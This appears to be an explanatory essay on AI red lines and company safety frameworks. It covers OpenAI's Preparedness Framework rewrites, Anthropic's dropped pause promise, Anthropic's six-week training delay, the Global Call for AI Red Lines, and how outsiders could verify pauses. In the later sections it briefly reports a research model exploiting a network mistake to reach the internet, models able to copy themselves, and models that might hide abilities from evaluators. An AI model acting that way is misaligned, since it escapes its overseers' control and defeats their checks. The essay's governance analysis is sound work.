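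People would probably not notice the exact point of no return even with perfect information about AI, because its timing depends on what they could still have done. In Kokotajlo's example, it passes when too little time remains to persuade rival companies to stop, and no test of a model can detect that. People can watch for the conditions that would bring it close, such as AI research that continues without human decisions, or copies of a model that nobody can shut down.

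Humanity is very unlikely to have passed the point of no return already, since people still direct the research, and OpenAI stopped and restarted training this summer. A reasonable estimate is that there is a one in four chance that some company will have AI that could replace its best researchers by the end of 2027. That is well below the AI Futures Project's forecast, mainly because agents remain unreliable at real work and METR's estimate is so uncertain. If such AI does arrive by then, there might be a one in five chance that people irreversibly lose control by the end of that year or shortly afterwards. Together, these estimates put the chance of losing control in that period at about 5%.

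Both numbers are guesses, and much less evidence supports the second. Someone else who thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence in 2027, but a 90% chance that developers could control it, also arrives at 5%. The first person would learn most from better measurements of AI research, and the second from tests of whether control methods still work on the strongest models.

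## What companies and governments do when a line is reached

A company whose model reaches a limit can stop work, add safeguards and carry on, or change the limit. In August 2026 OpenAI did all three in under two weeks, when it paused some work on Astra, added monitoring and announced that it was rewriting its safety framework. Companies usually add safeguards. Their pauses have been short, and a company can easily change a limit it wrote itself. Governments could set limits that companies can't rewrite, but none of their recent international proposals contains one.

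### OpenAI's rule for a Critical model

In December 2023, OpenAI first wrote down what it would do about a Critical model. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, only models that scored "high" or below "can be developed further", and OpenAI could release only those that scored "medium" or below. The scores were "post-mitigation", meaning they took safeguards into account. OpenAI could therefore keep developing a model with Critical abilities if safeguards lowered its score by one level, and release it if they lowered the score by two.

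Under the April 2025 version, if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Specifying safeguards is easier than building them, but the document separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The rules for releases changed more. OpenAI could now release a High model once it had strong safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reported that it would even consider releasing a Critical one if a rival had already released something similar.

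OpenAI announced another rewrite of its Preparedness Framework on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dates from 2023. The new version does not appear to have come out by early December, so outsiders can't tell whether the words "halt further development" will remain in it.

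OpenAI's other publications suggest that it will rely more on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that it now asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and it accepts that this slows its releases. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so an inconclusive test counts against going ahead. This is stricter in principle, but OpenAI's leaders would still decide whether a case was good enough.

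So far, OpenAI has responded to a Critical rating by restricting access. It released Astra with safeguards in September. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to help write working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

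Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI would have had to argue that its safeguards reduced GPT-6 Cyber's risk to "medium". That would have been hard to argue for a product designed to find and exploit flaws, however carefully OpenAI chose the customers.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies later adopted similar ones. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace the framework's history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. They write that Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause.

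The promise always had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version extended this to cases where any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the pause to be binding, which Anthropic didn't correct.

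Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the promise. It divides safeguards into two lists. Anthropic commits to the first list whatever its rivals do, and that list includes keeping its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse. The second list contains recommendations for the whole industry, such as protecting model weights against theft by states. Anthropic will adopt these only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

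In return, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report also covers unreleased models if they pose significant extra risks. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not regard as "hard commitments".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three main reasons for the change. The first is that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the trials finished. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but such uncertain results were not persuasive.

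Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a company could not provide some of the safeguards without outside help. Anthropic cites the think tank RAND, whose highest standard for protecting model weights is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. RAND says meeting that standard is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

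The third reason is the strongest because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a test. But it is an odd argument against a promise to pause, because the promise mattered most when a model needed safeguards that nobody could build yet. Anthropic's reason explains why keeping the promise would have required a large sacrifice, but it doesn't show that the promise was a bad one.

The ambiguity has some merit because it affects how a company judges its own models. Williams and Freund describe how a threshold that triggers a pause gives a company a strong reason not to declare that a model has reached it. An evaluator who suspects that a model is dangerous has to tell colleagues whose work would stop. Evaluators might report more honestly if the consequence were weaker.

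Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise, pause when necessary and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which is the option they prefer. Their first reaction was negative, and they still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing anything comparable to the Risk Reports.

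They were less troubled than other critics partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. That seems realistic, but even a promise people doubt has some value, because a company that breaks it publicly draws criticism. A company that concluded in a Risk Report that the danger was too high, then justified a release anyway, would attract much less attention.

### Whether the lines moved as models neared them

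Some people lost trust in Anthropic over version 3.0 because they felt it had made the pause sound firmer than it was. A harsher charge is that companies move their lines whenever a model gets close. The timing fits:

| Date | Change | How close the models were |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows the release of High models with safeguards, where the limit had been "medium" | OpenAI expected such models soon, and from the middle of the year it treated its models as High |
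| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the pause, along with a threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher | Anthropic said that its models had clearly approached some thresholds |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rewords its upper threshold for biological weapons | Two weeks or so before a model on which it found the judgement much less clear |
| August 2026 | OpenAI starts rewriting its framework | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical |

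One example is the research threshold that Anthropic dropped in February. A model would have reached it once it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely. Anthropic had promised that it would then publish an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 kept only the more distant threshold of two years of progress in one year.

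Version 3.0 also dropped all references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing although they were never a formal category. Less than two months later, the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities.

The timing of these changes doesn't prove a motive, because people often discover that a threshold is badly worded only when a model gets close enough to test it. Honest corrections would therefore come at the same moments, but they should tighten the rules about as often as they loosen them. Each of the first three changes made it easier to carry on, and nobody outside OpenAI knows yet whether the fourth did. Some changes did tighten the rules. In April 2025, OpenAI also began to track self-improvement as a separate danger and required safeguards against misbehaving models before large-scale use inside the company.

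The charge is therefore mostly fair in describing what the changes did, but its claim about the reasons for them is unproven. Companies could easily remove much of the suspicion by applying any looser rule only to models whose training starts after they publish it.

### Why a promise to stop is hard to keep

Suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance that things will go well if it builds very advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Roger Dearnaley used roughly these numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) to defend Anthropic's strategy. If the company stops alone, the rival gets there first and the chance falls to 60%. If everyone slowed down, the chance might rise to 90% (an invented figure), but no company can make that happen alone. So the company carries on and asks for rules that would bind everyone.

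The weak point is the company's confidence in itself, because its rival is probably just as confident. If each company gives itself an 80% chance of developing the technology safely and the other a 60% chance, their estimates average 70% whichever company wins. On that average, either could stop without making the world less safe. At most one of them can be right that it is the safer developer, and neither is a good judge of which.

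The calculation also treats the rival's speed as fixed. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy involves racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. He argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is a bad tradeoff if even the safest company's practices fall well short of what is needed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replies that competition can also improve safety. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. This probably works for practices that burden a company much less than losing good researchers would, but it is less likely to work for a pause of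 several months.

Companies find it easier to keep a red line on how their models are used than one that requires them to pause development. A company that refuses a contract knows how much money it is giving up and can keep developing its models, but it doesn't know in advance what it would lose by pausing. For example, Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of War ruled out using its models for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that act without human control. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to drop these limits. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter urging their companies to keep the same limits.

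On 20 September, a research model in training at OpenAI exploited a mistake in the company's network settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, though no threshold had triggered the pause. It has since built a control room that can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI has been at least as ready to stop work after an accident as after a test result, probably because there is less to dispute after an accident.

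Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of this pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes that all leading developers limit how far AI can surpass people until they have shown that their safeguards are sufficient. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of progress and agreement on how much monitoring must improve before anyone crosses each threshold.

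One measure OpenAI suggests is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower number means better predictions. Developers can calculate it for any model, and it changes smoothly as models improve. But it is a poor guide to what a model can do once someone has trained it on hacking tasks or given it tools. Companies would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data. OpenAI has not yet proposed a number.

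A shared limit would solve the problem only among the companies that accept it. Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The US lead is far shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. Lifland wants the United States to pause now to show that it is serious about getting one.

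People mainly disagree about how long safety research will take. American companies could perhaps manage a year of extra work alone, but not a decade.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Anthropic delayed the model even though its policy no longer contained a general promise to pause. It had also just announced that it met its threshold for automated research, though Amodei presented the delay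 as a way to hold the next generation to a higher standard.

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run. The median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later, about 5–7% of the length of the delay, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its researchers can still improve existing models and look for better methods, and the next run will benefit from whatever they find.

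Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses any new model that advances the frontier for research into making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days from every leading developer. Lifland estimated the effect of both on two milestones, assuming that developers keep up the wait as AI takes over more and more of the research:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
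|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A two-week rule could therefore matter more than a six-week delay, because it applies again with each new model. It also takes up a larger share of the time as research speeds up. A 14-day wait adds about 16% to the time between models if a company needs 90 days to develop the next one, and about 47% if it needs only 30.

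The estimate of two to three days counts only one possible benefit of the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the danger falls even if the next model arrives almost on time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei's September essay that preceded this one, says the value of slowing down depends on what people do with the time. Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers now have many examples of misbehaviour to study.

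Outsiders can't confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in an October stock market filing, which listed the cost of such measures as a risk to investors. Since false statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences, the filing is a good reason to believe that something was delayed. But a reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because it exempts safety research and Anthropic decides which projects count.

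### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Companies can't solve their own incentive problem, so many people have turned to governments. On 22 September 2025 the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, and the number later passed 300. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Several work for AI companies, including Pachocki at OpenAI and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security.

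The signatories ask governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026, and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They don't say what the red lines should be, but the organisers offer examples, including bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons, releasing AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction, and building systems that nobody could shut down immediately if people lost control of them. The organisers suggest that national regulators could license advanced systems and punish violations, while an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance.

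Leaving the lines open made it easier to collect signatures, but the examples still need a lot of work. One of them, based on the Beijing statement, would ban the development of any AI system that can copy itself without explicit human authorisation. Several models can probably do that already, so a treaty with this wording would put their developers in breach as soon as it took effect. The organisers also define red lines as prohibitions that hold under any circumstances, but they cite OpenAI's rule for Critical models as an early example. OpenAI can lift the halt that this rule requires by specifying safeguards, and it has released two models that it rates Critical.

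The organisers' timetable was more modest than the call. By the end of 2026 they hoped for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or for a group of willing countries to start negotiating a treaty. Even if that had happened on time, enforceable rules would have been years away. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which they cite as a precedent, came into force in 1997 after decades of talks.

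The campaign made some progress. In its first six months it held six workshops in five countries and talked to diplomats from more than twenty. The same six dangers came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. But the US government opposed the general idea. Days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI.

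### What governments have agreed

By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not agreed on the red lines the call asks for, though they had made some narrower agreements. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is a true red line, since no safeguard would make it acceptable to hand the decision to a machine, but neither country can inspect the other's command system to check compliance. According to Amodei, the White House has more recently taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

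An effective limit needs a threshold, a test for whether someone has crossed it, and a consequence for crossing it.

| Initiative in 2026 | Threshold | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (29 September) | None announced | Outside auditors, hired by the companies | None announced, and the accord is voluntary |
| China's plans for AI legislation (3 November) | Safety standards still to come | Not yet specified | Depends on the law |
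| Paris Call (9 November) | None | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None |
| UN Secretary-General's call (23 November) | None yet | Independent oversight, still to be designed | None yet |
| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact (30 November) | None yet | Independent checks, still to be designed | None yet |

The White House accord is the furthest along. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could eventually include a threshold, but a company can have good internal controls however capable its AI is.

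Six countries and ten companies have signed the Paris Call, but The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to pursue the Manchester Compact when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, a deadline almost a year later than the Global Call's.

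China's position is the hardest to determine. Its economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards that cover the whole life of an AI system. In the same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Such warnings could make an agreement with the United States easier, but they don't commit China to stopping at any particular point.

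None of the five contains a complete limit. If a company crossed one of the Global Call's example lines today, no international agreement would require it to stop. Governments commonly begin with voluntary promises and general principles, and auditors could later enforce a threshold if someone set one.

### What outsiders could check

A company or country will hesitate to stop if it can't tell whether its rivals have stopped. Computing power is the easiest thing to check from outside. The largest data centres are too big to hide, they use as much electricity as a city, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

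Suppose inspectors know that a data centre contains 100,000 chips, each of which can perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Six weeks is about 3.6 million seconds, so the most that anyone could do there in that time is:

100,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴ × 3.6 million ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations

The inspectors can rule out a larger training run at that site. But they can't tell whether the company trained anything, because it could have spent the six weeks using the same chips to answer customers' questions, which would have used about as much electricity. This is why nobody could confirm Anthropic's delay by watching its data centres. The same problem affects the rule that the AI Futures Project prefers, a cap on the computing power a company uses for AI research. To enforce it, someone would have to separate research from the company's other computing.

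| What a company might promise | What outsiders can check | What takes access to the company |
|---|---|---|
| To keep training runs below a certain size | The most its data centres could have done | How much went into each run |
| To delay a training run | Very little | The original plan and the records of what the chips did |
| Not to use a new model for research for 14 days | Very little | Records of use, and which projects count as safety work |
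| To stay below a capability threshold | Tests of released models | Tests of unreleased models, and how hard the testers tried |

Amodei called independent evaluators with roughly an employee's access the "key step" for verifying promises about the pace of development, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In September, Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They work in a secure space on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and how soon they may publish.

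Such access allowed METR to estimate the pace of Anthropic's research, but Anthropic still decided how much of the evidence the public could see. Unlike bank supervisors, these evaluators have no legal powers, and a company can stop inviting them. Amodei proposes making the access a legal requirement, which would fix this.

Even evaluators with full access would miss some things. A model might hide an ability from them, or a developer might run a secret project at a site they don't know about. Evaluators also can't help once weights have been stolen or published. The IAEA can keep track of uranium because it is hard to make and nobody can copy it. An equivalent agency for AI could count chips similarly, but a finished model is a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original.
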